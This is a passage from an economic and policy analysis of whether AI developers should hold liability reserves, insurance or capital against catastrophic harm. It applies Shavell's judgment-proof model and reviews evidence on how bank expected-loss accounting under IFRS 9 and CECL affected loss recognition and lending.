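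These policies support the case for AI reserves. An insurer that tests a system and sets a price has estimated its expected losses, which shows that this can be done for a defined system doing a defined job. Most of the cover is for deployers, though, and the limits suit a faulty customer-service agent, with the Anthropic settlement 30 times the larger limit.

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks with Aon's help. One of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would have paid for only a fifth of a settlement the size of Anthropic's, which was $1.5 billion.

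According to the same report, OpenAI had therefore considered insuring itself, either by setting aside money from investors or by creating a "captive", an insurance company owned by the business it insures. The parent pays premiums to the captive, which holds the money under an insurance regulator's supervision and pays claims from it. Airlines, oil companies and hospitals have used captives for decades.

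Unlike a reserve, a captive would set aside real money, but it may affect reported profit less than one might expect. When OpenAI and its captive publish joint accounts, the premium between them cancels out, and the same accounting rule applies as without a captive. OpenAI could hold $1 billion in a captive against next year's claims and show no expense for them this year. The captive would also insure OpenAI itself, so injured people would normally still have to win or settle a claim against the company before the captive paid.

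## Economic theory: when a reserve changes what a developer does

A new expense in a company's accounts reduces harm only if it changes how the company behaves, and it helps the people harmed only if they can collect more as a result. Economists study both effects by asking how a company acts when it could owe more than it owns.

### The judgment-proof firm

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. The term applies to rich companies too, since a developer with $100 billion is judgment-proof against a claim for $500 billion. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how such a firm behaves. His firm has assets A and may cause an accident with harm H. It operates under strict liability, which means that it owes damages whether or not it was careless. After an accident it pays the smaller of A and H, so

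firm's expected payment = probability × min(A, H)

society's expected harm = probability × H

Take a developer with A = $100 billion and a 1% chance each year of causing H = $500 billion of harm. (The 1% is only for illustration.) The developer expects to pay 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. Society expects to lose 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. The victims bear the other $4 billion.

Shavell concludes that the firm may sell a product it should drop. If a model earns $3 billion a year before any claims, selling it gains shareholders $2 billion but leaves society $2 billion worse off. He also concludes that the firm spends too little on safety. A testing programme that halves the chance of catastrophe saves society $2.5 billion a year, but the developer will pay at most $0.5 billion for it.

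The size of the shortfall depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1% divided by the developer's safety spending in billions of dollars, so $1 billion leaves a 1% chance and $2 billion leaves 0.5%. With all amounts in billions of dollars, a developer that minimises the sum of its safety spending and expected payment then spends the square root of 0.01 × min(A, H).

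| Developer's assets | Safety spending it chooses | Chance of catastrophe | Society's expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.45 billion | 2.24% | $11.2 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 1% | $5 billion |
| $500 billion or more | $2.24 billion | 0.45% | $2.24 billion |

Shavell finds a smaller problem under a negligence rule, where a firm owes nothing if it took proper care. In the example, proper care costs $2.24 billion a year. The developer with $100 billion would still take less than proper care, because doing so costs it only $2 billion, half in safety spending and half in expected payments. With $125 billion or more, it would take proper care and avoid liability. This assumes that a court can determine what proper care is, which is hard for a technology that changes every few months.

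A later reply, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that Shavell treats care as effort that doesn't reduce the firm's assets. If care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. A firm that would lose everything in an accident spends money on safety that claimants might otherwise have taken, so safety effectively costs the firm slightly less than the amount it spends. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the discount is about one cent per dollar.

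### What a $5 billion reserve changes

In Shavell's model, a reserve that is only a bookkeeping entry has no effect. Current accounting rules would not let the developer record anything for a 1% chance of a future catastrophe. Suppose a new rule made it record the full expected harm of $5 billion. It would still have the same cash and data centres. If the catastrophe happened, claimants could still collect $100 billion, or 20 cents for each dollar lost. The shareholders would still have a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, so the developer would still spend $1 billion on safety.

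The reserve does show managers a number that they could otherwise ignore. Shareholders expect to pay $1 billion, but the reserve is $5 billion because it includes $4 billion that the company would owe but never pay. The reserve changes something only if a person acts on the reported figure or a contract or law ties a consequence to it.

### How a reserve could change behaviour

Dividends and share buybacks are the simplest case. Company law generally stops a company from paying out more than its surplus of assets over liabilities and share capital. If the reserve blocks a $5 billion dividend, the money stays in the company, where claimants can reach it. The developer's expected payment rises by 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, which is a weak incentive. Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, lets directors calculate the surplus from the current values of assets and liabilities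 instead of their book values, so a fast-growing developer could probably pay the dividend anyway. Few developers would want to, and Mowshowitz titles one section of his reading of Anthropic's prospectus "There Will Be No Dividends".

A reserve may have a sharper effect through loan contracts, many of which require the borrower to keep its capital above a set level. If a heavily indebted developer has $12 billion of capital and has promised to keep at least $10 billion, a $5 billion reserve puts it in breach, and the lender can demand that it repay the loan or take less risk. But because the lender is protecting its own loan, it may settle for a secured claim on the data centres, which would leave less for victims. Many loan contracts also exclude non-cash expenses, so the reserve may not cause a breach.

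A legal capital requirement would be harder to negotiate away. The same developer would have to raise $3 billion from shareholders or shrink its business. Bank reserves affect lending largely through capital requirements, so a reserve rule copied from banking without one would omit the main way reserves change what banks do.

Managers' pay could matter more. A chief executive whose bonus is 0.1% of profit loses $5 million when the company records the $5 billion reserve. Halving the chance of catastrophe would halve the reserve and restore $2.5 million of the bonus. The executive would have a personal stake in the whole expected harm, including the part shareholders would never pay. But the executive would gain the same $2.5 million by persuading the auditor that the chance was 0.5% all along. Boards can also base bonuses on an "adjusted" profit that leaves out the reserve.

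Investors might learn something from a reserve, since managers know more about their models than outsiders do. A large reserve is believable because it reduces reported profit. A small one is less informative because both a safe developer and an overconfident one would report it. Investors who care only about their own losses would lower their valuation of the company by the $1 billion they expect to lose, not by $5 billion.

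### Product prices and who is liable

A developer that understands its risks will include expected payments in its prices whether or not they appear in its accounts. A reserve raises prices only if managers base prices on reported costs. In that case, on revenue of $50 billion, the $5 billion reserve would add 10% to prices, compared with 2% for the $1 billion that shareholders expect to pay.

The effect of a reserve also depends on how the developer charges for access. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models a developer that sells access to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for bookings. If the developer charges by the token (a small unit of text), each use adds to the agency's bill, so the agency uses the model less. A flat subscription has no such effect. A developer that passes on the cost of its reserve through token prices would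 therefore reduce risky use, while one that raises its subscription fee would mostly just collect more money.

In Tsoy's main model, only the businesses suffer when the chatbot makes a mistake. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model earns higher fees, but it may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Tsoy finds similar results if the developer is liable instead. This makes sense if the two sides bargain over the fee, since they can use it to shift the cost between them. The model covers ordinary errors, not catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes that businesses know how much the developer has invested in safety.

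*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) drops that last assumption. In its model, a professional such as a doctor decides whether to use an AI system and whether to check its answer. The doctor cannot see how much the developer has spent on accuracy, so the developer cannot charge more for a more accurate system, and only liability gives it a reason to spend. Making the doctor liable is better only when it is critical that the doctor checks the answers. If the doctor bears all the liability, the developer owes nothing, so it records no reserve and has no reason to improve accuracy, which is why a reserve rule can't replace a liability rule.

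De Chiara and colleagues also find that better technology can backfire, because people stop checking it. A developer that cut its reserve in proportion to the fall in its model's error rate could hold too little, because a larger share of the remaining errors would reach patients.

### Bankruptcy and ring-fencing

Suppose the $100 billion developer collapses after the catastrophe, and its suppliers claim $200 billion for computing contracts that it can no longer honour. With $700 billion of claims on $100 billion of assets, everyone gets about 14 cents in the dollar, and victims receive $71.4 billion. If the developer had put $5 billion in a ring-fenced fund beforehand, victims would receive all of it and then share the other $95 billion with the suppliers. Their total would be $72.7 billion, only about $1.2 billion more.

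If the law required victims to be paid before all other creditors, they would get the whole $100 billion without anyone setting cash aside. Lenders and suppliers would have more to lose from an accident, so they would probably charge risky developers more or watch them more closely. The law would not directly affect the shareholders, who would lose everything with or without it.

### Why a reserve usually brings no tax deduction

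US companies calculate taxable income separately from the profit they report to investors. For tax purposes, a company usually deducts damages for an injury only when it pays the injured person. An IRS memorandum explains that this holds even after the company has lost in court. A developer that reserves $50 million therefore reports a lower profit but pays the same tax that year. At the 21% federal rate, it saves $10.5 million in tax when it pays the claims. If it expects enough future profit to use that deduction, it can usually record the saving as an asset, so the reserve lowers its capital by $39.5 million.

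Congress adopted the payment rule in 1984, mainly because money is worth more now than later. If the developer could deduct the $50 million today for claims it will pay in ten years, it could invest the $10.5 million tax saving at 5% and have $17.1 million by then.

Putting cash aside usually does not let a company deduct the expense sooner. Under the federal tax regulation published on eCFR, paying money into a trust or escrow account does not count as paying the victim. In one of the regulation's examples, a manufacturer settles a claim over cancer-causing products by buying a $491,129 annuity, which will pay the victim $50,000 a year for 25 years. Because the manufacturer still owns the annuity, it can deduct only the $50,000 paid each year.

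The tax code favours buying insurance over building a fund, even if both would pay the same claims. In the regulation's examples, a toy maker can deduct a $500,000 insurance premium in the year it pays, although a premium that covers several years may have to be spread over them. The company cannot deduct the part of each claim that it has agreed to bear until it pays the victim. Premiums paid to a captive insurer are deductible only if the tax authorities accept the arrangement as real insurance, and they often refuse when the captive covers only its parent.

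*Section 461* of the tax code makes an exception for reserves that another provision specifically allows, such as those of insurance companies. A company can also deduct cash that it pays into a court-supervised settlement fund, as in the case that Ezel's *Private Letter Ruling 201803005* (2018) summarises. Such funds pay claims over past events, so they would not help with future harm. An early deduction would be worth less to a developer with large losses anyway, because it has little taxable income.

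### Reserves, capital and insurance compared

Mandatory insurance can solve the problem that a reserve does not. If the developer had to insure the full $500 billion, a fair premium would be 1% of that, or $5 billion a year. The reserve is the same amount, but the developer actually spends the premium. If the developer halves the risk and the insurer notices, the premium falls by $2.5 billion a year, which equals the reduction in expected harm to society.

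Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares mandatory insurance with a rule that firms must own a minimum amount of assets. Insurance is better if insurers can see how careful each firm is and price accordingly, but it may be worse if they can't. In one of his examples, put in millions of dollars, a firm has assets of $50 million and can adopt a safety measure that costs $2.49 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%. An accident would take everything the firm has, so the measure is worth 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million, and the firm adopts it. After paying a premium of about $3.7 million, the firm has only $46.3 million to lose, so the measure is worth about $2.3 million and the firm drops it.

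A minimum asset rule preserves the incentive to be careful but shuts out firms that could pay for the harm they cause on average. To guarantee full payment, the developer in the example would need $500 billion in assets, although it could easily pay the expected $5 billion a year. Shavell concludes that the best minimum is lower than the possible harm, which means accepting that some victims will go unpaid.

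Shavell's case for both rules is weaker when the victims are the firm's own customers, because people pay less for a product they know to be dangerous, which already gives the firm a reason to make it safer. That incentive is limited for AI models, whose risks customers often cannot judge, but it is missing entirely for harm to outsiders, who buy nothing from the firm. Such requirements are therefore easiest to justify for harm to outsiders.

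For a $500 billion catastrophe, the options compare as follows.

| Rule | Effect on safety | Available to victims and other claimants | Idle money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion reserve | None in the model | $100 billion | None |
| $5 billion ring-fenced fund | None in the model | $100 billion, with $5 billion for victims alone | $5 billion |
| $500 billion minimum capital | Full incentive, for any firm that can meet it | $500 billion, if the assets hold their value | None required, since capital can be in data centres |
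| $500 billion insurance | Full incentive, if insurers can see precautions | $500 billion, plus the developer's assets | None at the developer, but the insurer needs large financial assets |

Holding a reserve costs a developer the extra return it could earn by investing the money in its business. If the business could earn 12% and a safe fund earns 4%, each $5 billion in the fund costs $400 million a year. A fund large enough to cover the whole catastrophe would cost $40 billion a year, eight times the expected harm. Insurance is cheaper when an insurer can use the same money to back many unrelated risks, but correlated AI losses would remove that advantage.

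No insurer could sell this developer a $500 billion policy today. Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage. All US property and casualty insurers together have around $1.1 trillion of capital to spare. A $20 billion policy would cost the developer about $200 million a year at a fair price and raise the money available from $100 billion to $120 billion. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, but he concludes that insurance would do little about the judgment-proof problem at the largest developers. He expects more from insurers' inspections and safety research.

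Another way around the limit is to charge the developer before any harm occurs. A government could collect the $5 billion each year as a risk-based fee, an idea Trout (2024) develops in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of companies racing to build human-level AI, the leader instead places a large sum with an independent custodian before deployment and forfeits it if it deploys without a safety certificate. The penalty has to come before the catastrophe because the worst kind would leave nobody to collect it. An early penalty is also far more certain. A developer that would forfeit $10 billion for skipping certification has an expected loss ten times as large as one with a 1% chance of losing $100 billion.

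Paying victims through developers has its own costs. Shavell cites a 2002 survey which found that victims in the US injury system received only 42% of what defendants paid, with lawyers and others taking the rest. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can leave the people it protects worse off if their cost of insuring against injury rises by more than the added safety is worth.

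### Is a highly valued developer judgment-proof?

The largest developers have enough money to pay for ordinary harm. Trout found in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion judgment, while many start-ups probably could not. He considered Anthropic a doubtful case when investors valued it at about $60 billion. Anthropic now has $131 billion in cash, more than six times such a judgment.

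Small companies that build on the large models, by contrast, may owe more in damages than they can pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes young companies that sell AI legal help as a classic judgment-proof problem. A start-up with $2 million in the bank could owe more than that after giving the same wrong advice to a few hundred clients. Many of these companies also limit their liability in their terms of service. A harmed client may then have to seek compensation from the model's developer, if the law allows it.

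A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt any AI developer. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) illustrates the scale with the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, over 100 times Anthropic's cash.

The hard cases are in between, where the answer depends on the developer's market value after the event. Say the stock market values the $100 billion developer at $1 trillion, because investors expect large profits later. The developer then causes $500 billion of harm. If the business is still worth $700 billion before counting the claims, the developer can sell $500 billion of new shares, pay all the claims and leave the old shareholders with $200 billion. If the business is worth only $300 billion, no investor will put in $500 billion. The developer goes bankrupt, and its creditors share what is left.

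An accident that leads to claims is also likely to reduce the developer's market value, because customers may leave and regulators may withdraw the model. Trout adds that much of a start-up's value lies in its algorithms and staff. Algorithms are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and California law lets employees leave for a competitor. A high market value before the accident is therefore poor evidence that victims would be paid.

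The company's $1 trillion value may still make the developer careful. In Shavell's model, a firm can lose only its current assets, but Trout points to work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the owners of a bankrupt firm also lose its future profits. If a catastrophe would wipe out the whole $1 trillion, the shareholders' expected loss is $10 billion a year, twice society's expected harm. Such a developer could have reason to spend more on safety than Shavell's formula suggests, and perhaps even to spend too much. This incentive is weaker if shareholders expect the government to rescue the company, or if the harm would be hard to trace back to it.

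The same model predicts less care than Shavell's when the firm fears commercial failure more than lawsuits. Suppose six more months of testing would halve the 1% chance of catastrophe but add a 2% chance that a competitor takes the whole market. Testing would save shareholders an expected $5 billion (0.5% of $1 trillion) but cost them an expected $20 billion (2% of $1 trillion), so the developer releases its AI early. A $5 billion reserve would not change that choice, but a deposit of more than $15 billion would if the developer forfeited it for skipping the tests.

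## What studies of banks found after the change

In Shavell's model, a reserve that exists only in the accounts does not change what a company does. Researchers could test this with banks because thousands of them switched from reserving for incurred losses to reserving for expected losses between 2018 and 2023, some of them years before others. They compared the earlier and later groups to see whether banks recorded losses sooner and whether the switch led them to lend less.

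### Did banks record losses sooner?

The IASB's *Post-implementation Review IFRS 9 Financial Instruments—Impairment* (2024) concludes that the new rule is "working as intended" and has no fatal flaws. Almost all respondents said that banks now record losses sooner than under IAS 39. But the board heard little from investors and other users of the accounts, who wrote one of the 79 comment letters, while standard-setters and accountancy bodies wrote 35.

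Statistical studies mostly agree with the letters. Researchers usually check whether a bank's reserves this year rise along with the bad loans that appear next year. A strong link suggests the bank is anticipating its losses. Kim, Ng and Wang (2021) studied about 50,000 quarterly observations from 33 countries, 20 of which had adopted IFRS 9. According to the IASB's *Review of academic literature* (2023), they found that after adoption, banks recorded losses sooner, and that the change was larger at risky banks and at banks that had held small reserves.

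López-Espinosa, Ormazabal and Sakasai (2021) measured how much reserves changed at a sample of banks on the day of the switch. Reserves rose in more than 90% of cases, with a median increase of 14% and a mean of 20%. Most of the increase covered loans that had not defaulted.

The most detailed evidence is less favorable. Behn and Couaillier's 2023 paper, *Same same but different*, uses about 30 million loan observations from the euro area, where some banks apply IFRS 9 and others still apply older national rules, which mostly follow the incurred-loss approach. Many firms borrow from both kinds of bank, so the researchers could compare the reserves that two banks held against loans to the same firm in the same quarter. This rules out differences caused by one bank having worse borrowers.

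The IFRS 9 banks held larger reserves before a default and raised them slightly as it approached. But much like the other banks, they still recorded most of the loss at default or shortly after. One reason is that they were slow to recognize that loans were in trouble. Many loans were still in Stage 1, the category for healthy loans, shortly before the borrower defaulted. Loans in Stage 2 also needed a large increase in reserves at default, though a smaller one than Stage 1 loans did.

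Gebhardt (2016) found a similar pattern when he worked out what losses banks would have recorded on Greek government bonds during the debt crisis, between 2009 and 2011, if IFRS 9 had already applied. The losses would probably have appeared earlier than under IAS 39, but they would still have been late and small compared with the fall in the bonds' market price.

An expected-loss rule therefore makes a company recognize losses only as early as it can predict them. Banks fail to predict many defaults until shortly before they happen, even with years of payment records for each borrower. An AI developer would lack even the warning that a missed payment gives a bank.

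### Better information, at a price

Having to estimate losses may be useful even when the estimate is poor. Kim and colleagues (2023) studied US bank holding companies from 2017 to 2021 and found that CECL improved the information banks produce about their loans. In *When Forward-Looking Accounting Meets an Unexpected Crisis*, Chen and Huang (2026) list better screening of applicants and monitoring of borrowers among the results. The improvement was also associated with fewer defaults. A bank that must estimate lifetime losses has to collect data on its borrowers and their local economies, and its loan officers can use the same data to decide whom to lend to. The gains were greater at larger banks and at banks that spent more on data systems and staff for CECL.

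Shavell's model leaves out this effect because the firm in it already knows the chance of an accident. A real developer may not know it, and to estimate a reserve it would have to count incidents, sort them by cause and work out what each kind costs. Its engineers could then use those records to decide which faults to fix first. This is perhaps the best argument for a reserve that sets no money aside, since the records would help even if no investor read the figure.

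Small American banks say that CECL brought them costs but no benefit. *CECL's true costs come into focus* (Stein and Gullette, 2026) reports an American Bankers Association survey in which 57% of community banks said they rely on economic forecasts from outside firms, and 70% said outside vendors run the loss estimate or play a significant part in it. Stein and Gullette write that auditors often insist on extensive documentation even when bank examiners do not, and that reserves on the main kinds of loans have barely changed. They quote one banker who called CECL "a lot more cost for no change in the end result."

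Stein and Gullette work for the association, which wants relief for its members, and they give no total for the cost. But a senior regulator has also criticized the rule. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a FASB roundtable in May 2026 that CECL "has not improved loss recognition or enhanced risk management," according to Bloomberg Tax's *Banking Official Flags Costs of Loan Loss Accounting Overhaul* (2026). She asked for repeal, an exemption or a simpler method for community banks. At the same meeting, the credit union regulator's chief accountant credited the rule with more robust analysis but also wanted simpler options for small lenders, according to America's Credit Unions' *Impact of CECL includes higher cost, complexity*. FASB expected to finish its own review of CECL by the end of 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman calls for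 CECL repeal* (2026).

The two sets of findings are consistent if the benefit depends on a bank's size. A bank with 300 local borrowers already knows most of them, so its managers learn little from buying a forecast of national unemployment. A large bank knows its borrowers mainly through data. The largest banks did much of the work of adopting IFRS 9 outside the United States, and the IASB's *Feedback summary* (2023) reports that respondents there said the benefits outweighed the costs. The comparison suggests that a reserve requirement for AI should start with the largest developers and exempt a start-up with 40 customers, which can contact each of them directly.

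### How reserves can deepen a slump

The main criticism of expected-loss rules is that they are procyclical. When forecasts worsen, banks raise their reserves, and the extra expense reduces their capital. A bank close to its legal minimum cannot easily sell new shares in a slump, so it lends less. Firms that cannot borrow then cut jobs or fail, which worsens the forecasts again.

Suppose the bank with $10 million of five-year loans has $900,000 of capital left after its opening reserve, and the law requires capital of at least 8% of its loans, or $800,000. When the large employer closes and 200 borrowers become riskier, the bank has to increase its reserve.

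| | Strict incurred-loss rule | IFRS 9 | CECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve before the closure | $0 | $80,000 | $384,000 |
| Increase when the employer closes | $0 | $197,000 | $136,000 |
| Capital left | $900,000 | $703,000 | $764,000 |
| Loans this capital can support | $11.3 million | $8.8 million | $9.6 million |

Under IFRS 9, the bank must find $97,000 of new capital or let about $1.2 million of loans run off without replacing them, before any of the 200 borrowers has missed a payment. Under CECL, the shortfall is smaller because the bank recorded more of the loss at the start, but that also meant it needed $304,000 more capital than the IFRS 9 bank to make the loans.

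The incurred-loss rule only postpones the problem until the borrowers default, often in the middle of the slump. The expected-loss rule can be better or worse than this, depending on how early the bank sees the slump coming. With two years' warning, the bank can build the reserve out of good profits before the slump, but if the slump is a surprise, it has to make the whole increase in the first few weeks.

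### What the models predict

Researchers have modeled this process and reached different results, mostly because they make different assumptions about foresight and how quickly banks react. In *From Incurred to Expected Loss*, Abad, Ikeda and Suarez (2025) model one typical euro-area bank that lends to companies. The economy switches between expansion and contraction, and loans move between standard, substandard and non-performing as it does. The bank knows the odds of a switch but not the date. It can build capital only by keeping profits, so it cannot sell shares when it runs short. Each year it chooses how much to lend and how much to pay its shareholders.

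| Rule | Average lending, compared with the incurred-loss rule | Gap in total loans between expansions and contractions |
|---|---|---|
| Incurred loss | – | 6.9% |
| IFRS 9 | 0.9% lower | 7.4% |
| CECL | 13.5% lower | 9.4% |

Both new rules make lending fluctuate more, though IFRS 9 does so only slightly. CECL's larger effect is to reduce average lending. Because a bank must record lifetime losses on every new loan, it needs more of its shareholders' money for each one, so it makes fewer loans in both good and bad years. In return, it is less likely to fail.

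The two rules also cause the swings in different ways. Under CECL, new loans become less profitable in a contraction, so the bank makes fewer of them even when it has capital to spare. Under IFRS 9, the bank more often runs out of capital, because many loans move from Stage 1 to Stage 2 at once. Such a move can be large. Gaffney and McCann (2019) estimate that about 30% of the Irish mortgages that borrowers were still paying at the end of 2015 would have belonged in Stage 2.

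Before CECL took effect, Federal Reserve economists Loudis and Ranish reached a milder conclusion in *CECL and the Credit Cycle* (2019). They estimated how US banks would have lent between 1998 and 2014 if CECL had always applied. To do this, they estimated banks' reserves in each quarter under three assumptions about how well banks could have predicted losses, and assumed that banks gradually adjust lending and dividends to bring capital back to its usual level. In their results, banks lend a little less before the 2008 crisis and a little more after it. Swings in loan growth become slightly smaller overall, although the largest fall in lending becomes slightly worse.

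The dampening is stronger when losses are easier to predict and when banks adjust faster. Loudis and Ranish use this to explain why Covas and Nelson (2018) had predicted a much deeper fall in lending during the crisis. Covas and Nelson assumed that banks would not react to their larger reserves until the worst of the slump, so all the cuts would come then.

Loudis and Ranish also assume that average lending stays the same in the long run, while Abad and colleagues find that it falls by more than a tenth under CECL. That difference is much larger than any disagreement about the cycle. It comes from whether the model allows banks to turn down loans that are no longer worth making because they need more capital.

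A third model, by Buesa, Población García and Tarancón (2019), reverses the ranking. In *Measuring the procyclicality of impairment accounting regimes*, they find that IFRS 9 is less procyclical than IAS 39 but more procyclical than CECL. But they measure the effect of bad loans on banks' profits, and a rule can make profits more stable without doing the same for lending.

### Where models and data clash

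A Basel Committee working paper, *The procyclicality of loan loss provisions* (2021), reviewed more than 90 studies and found only five that compared expected-loss rules with the incurred-loss rule. Two suggested that expected-loss rules were more procyclical, and three suggested the opposite. None of the five had yet appeared in a journal, and none examined the effects on jobs and output.

Data from before the reform favoured it. Under the old rule, the banks that recorded losses latest also tended to cut lending most in recessions, which seems to contradict the models in which early recording makes a slump worse. But the banks that recorded losses early had chosen to do so. A cautious bank may record losses early, keep more capital and pick safer borrowers, in which case its caution explains why it went on lending more than its accounting does. Forcing every bank to record losses early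 does not make careless banks cautious in other ways.

Most of the models take the loans that banks made under the old rule and recalculate the reserves under the new one, as if banks would have made the same loans under either rule. According to the review, such assumptions about behaviour are poorly established and sometimes unrealistic.

It also points out that researchers use "procyclical" in two senses. One means only that reserves rise when the economy shrinks, which is unavoidable because more borrowers struggle to repay. The other, which worries policymakers, is a loop in which higher reserves reduce lending, which deepens the slump. To show that this loop exists, a researcher has to separate the loans banks refused from the loans firms no longer wanted, and almost none of the studies had done this.

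### Lending after the switch

Lending to small firms fell soon after IFRS 9 took effect, while most economies were growing. Ertan (2022), a working paper summarised by IASB staff, compared 80 large banks in 21 countries between 2014 and 2019. In the two years after the switch, banks that adopted IFRS 9 reduced their lending to small and medium-sized firms by an estimated 16–20% compared with banks that did not. They also charged these firms more and asked for more collateral.

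Ertan found no sign that a shortage of capital caused the cut. The cut was larger at banks with publicly traded shares and at banks where more of the chief executive's pay varied with results. Ertan concludes that managers feared swings in reported profit. AI developers have no capital requirement, but if Ertan is right, a reserve can change what a company does simply because its managers care about the profit they report.

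The estimate is high, and other studies suggest that the effect varies widely. López-Espinosa and Penalva (2023) followed the eight listed Spanish banks from 2014 to 2020. The IASB's *Literature review update* (2024) reports that small banks that recorded losses promptly lent less, while large banks' lending did not change, even during the pandemic. Eight banks are too few to be conclusive, but they include some of the largest in Europe.

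### The pandemic in the United States and Europe

The pandemic was the first large shock to banks under the new rules, and no bank's loan model had predicted it. Most large and mid-sized US banks had adopted CECL on 1 January 2020, about ten weeks before much of the country shut down. Smaller banks were still using the incurred-loss rule.

*New Accounting Framework Faces Its First Test* (Loudis, Pechenik and colleagues, 2021), an early study for the Federal Reserve, found limited evidence that larger reserves under CECL were associated with less lending. Later academic work found clearer effects. According to Chen and Huang's summary of this work, Chen, Dou, Ryan and Zou (2025) found that banks that had adopted CECL before the pandemic raised their reserves and slowed their loan growth during the recession. Yang (2025) found that banks similarly cut the supply of credit and also sold more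 of the loans they had made, which passes the need for a reserve to the buyer. Granja and Nagel (2025) found that CECL raised interest rates on consumer loans.

The American results are hard to interpret because the government was supporting both borrowers and banks. Through the Paycheck Protection Program, banks made about $800 billion of loans to small businesses, and the government guaranteed these loans and forgave most of them. Because a guaranteed loan needs almost no reserve, a bank's loan growth in 2020 depended partly on how many of these loans it made, whichever accounting rule it used. The aid also prevented many of the defaults that banks had reserved for, so they could release those reserves within about a year.

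Banks could also choose to postpone CECL under the CARES Act, the emergency law of March 2020. Those that went ahead may have been better prepared or had more capital than those that waited, and either difference could affect their lending. If stronger banks chose CECL, a simple comparison of the two groups would make the rule look less harmful than it was. Comparing large banks with small ones that were not yet due to switch creates a different problem, because large and small banks lend to different customers.

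In Europe, Behn and Couaillier found that IFRS 9 banks raised their reserves and moved more loans to Stage 2 in the pandemic, even though defaults hardly rose. The effect on the banks' capital was modest. They calculate that banks could have absorbed two or three times as much without cutting their lending, and suggest that people may have exaggerated the danger of procyclicality. But the effect was modest partly because banks with little spare capital recorded less of the expected loss, adding less to their reserves than stronger banks did even for the same borrower.

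### China

The comparison was cleaner in China because banks did not choose which rule to follow. Listed banks had to switch to expected losses by 2018 or 2019, while unlisted banks kept the old rule. The government also did not send large amounts of aid to firms through the banks.

Chen and Huang used more than 540,000 monthly loan records from one large province, each covering one firm and one bank, from January 2018 to December 2021. They compared how much the two kinds of bank lent to the same firm in the same month. If a restaurant chain wanted less credit in March 2020, it wanted less from both of its banks, so any remaining difference in lending probably came from the banks.

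After the outbreak, the expected-loss banks were less likely than the other banks to make a new loan, and when they did lend, they lent 1.7% to 3.2% less, depending on the method of comparison. Their interest rate spread, the margin a bank charges above a benchmark rate, was about 3.3% higher, which turns a spread of 3 percentage points into roughly 3.1. Fewer of their loans went bad. The cuts in lending were largest at the banks that had added most to their reserves and for the riskiest borrowers. They were linked mainly to reserves on loans that had not defaulted, where the old and new rules differ most.

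Firms that relied on these banks also suffered. If the share of a firm's pre-pandemic borrowing that came from expected-loss banks was one standard deviation higher, its total bank loans fell by 3.0% and its revenue by 3.3%, compared with otherwise similar firms. These differences lasted throughout the two years that the researchers could observe. They estimate that 59 listed banks would have lent 4.37 trillion yuan more under the old rule, or about 1.4% of all the financing outstanding in China at the end of 2021. They assume for this estimate that the rest of the country behaved like one province.

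The comparison has weaknesses. Listed banks are larger than unlisted ones, and regulators watch them more closely, so they might have been more careful in a crisis under any accounting rule. According to the IASB's staff, unlisted banks were due to adopt the new standard in January 2021, which would make the two groups more alike in the last year of the data. Even so, this is the best evidence that an expected-loss rule can reduce lending after a surprise. The effect per loan is a few per cent.

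### Capital relief and buffers

Regulators have tried to keep the early reserves without the cuts in lending. When the new rules began, they gave banks several years to absorb the effect on capital. In the European Union, banks could add part of the extra reserves back to their regulatory capital, with the share shrinking each year from 2018 to 2022. Regulators expanded this relief during the pandemic. Banks' accounts still showed the full reserve, so investors could see the expected loss, but the banks did not move as close to their legal minimum for capital.

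US regulators let banks delay most of CECL's effect on capital for two years and then phase it in over three more. In reply to the Federal Reserve's early study, ABA Banking Journal (2022) argued that this relief had worked well and that the pandemic was an "awful time" to judge CECL. If that is right, lending held up partly because regulators had delayed the effect on capital, and the pandemic provides little evidence of what CECL would do without relief.

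An AI developer is always in the position of a bank with full relief, because no regulator sets its capital. A capital requirement would bring back the procyclical link.

Another remedy is a countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good years and may use in bad ones. Abad and colleagues tested a buffer of 1% that drops to zero as soon as a contraction begins. When they added it to the existing requirements, the gap in lending between good and bad times shrank by about 2 percentage points, more than enough to offset the effect of IFRS 9. But average lending fell by 5.1% under IFRS 9 and 9.0% under CECL, because banks had to hold the extra capital during expansions.

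They then lowered the permanent requirement by 1% to make room for the buffer. Average lending rose by 1.8% under IFRS 9 and 3.8% under CECL, and the swings still became smaller. This time, though, the bank's chance of failing in a contraction rose by 0.7 percentage points under IFRS 9 and 0.5 under CECL.

### Spain's dynamic provisions

Spain had built a buffer into its loan-loss reserves years before the crisis. From July 2000, the Bank of Spain made banks record a loss each year roughly equal to their average annual loss over an economic cycle, whatever they lost that year. Suppose a bank loses 1% of its loans in an average year. In a good year it loses 0.4%, but it still records 1% and adds the other 0.6% to a reserve. After five good years the reserve is 3% of loans. When losses rise to 2% in a slump, the bank again records 1% and takes the rest from the reserve, which lasts for three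 such years.

Unlike an expected-loss rule, this does not require the bank to forecast the slump. The bank only has to know the long-run average and assume that good years will end. But its profit then looks steadier than its business is, which is the smoothing that the incurred-loss rule was meant to prevent.

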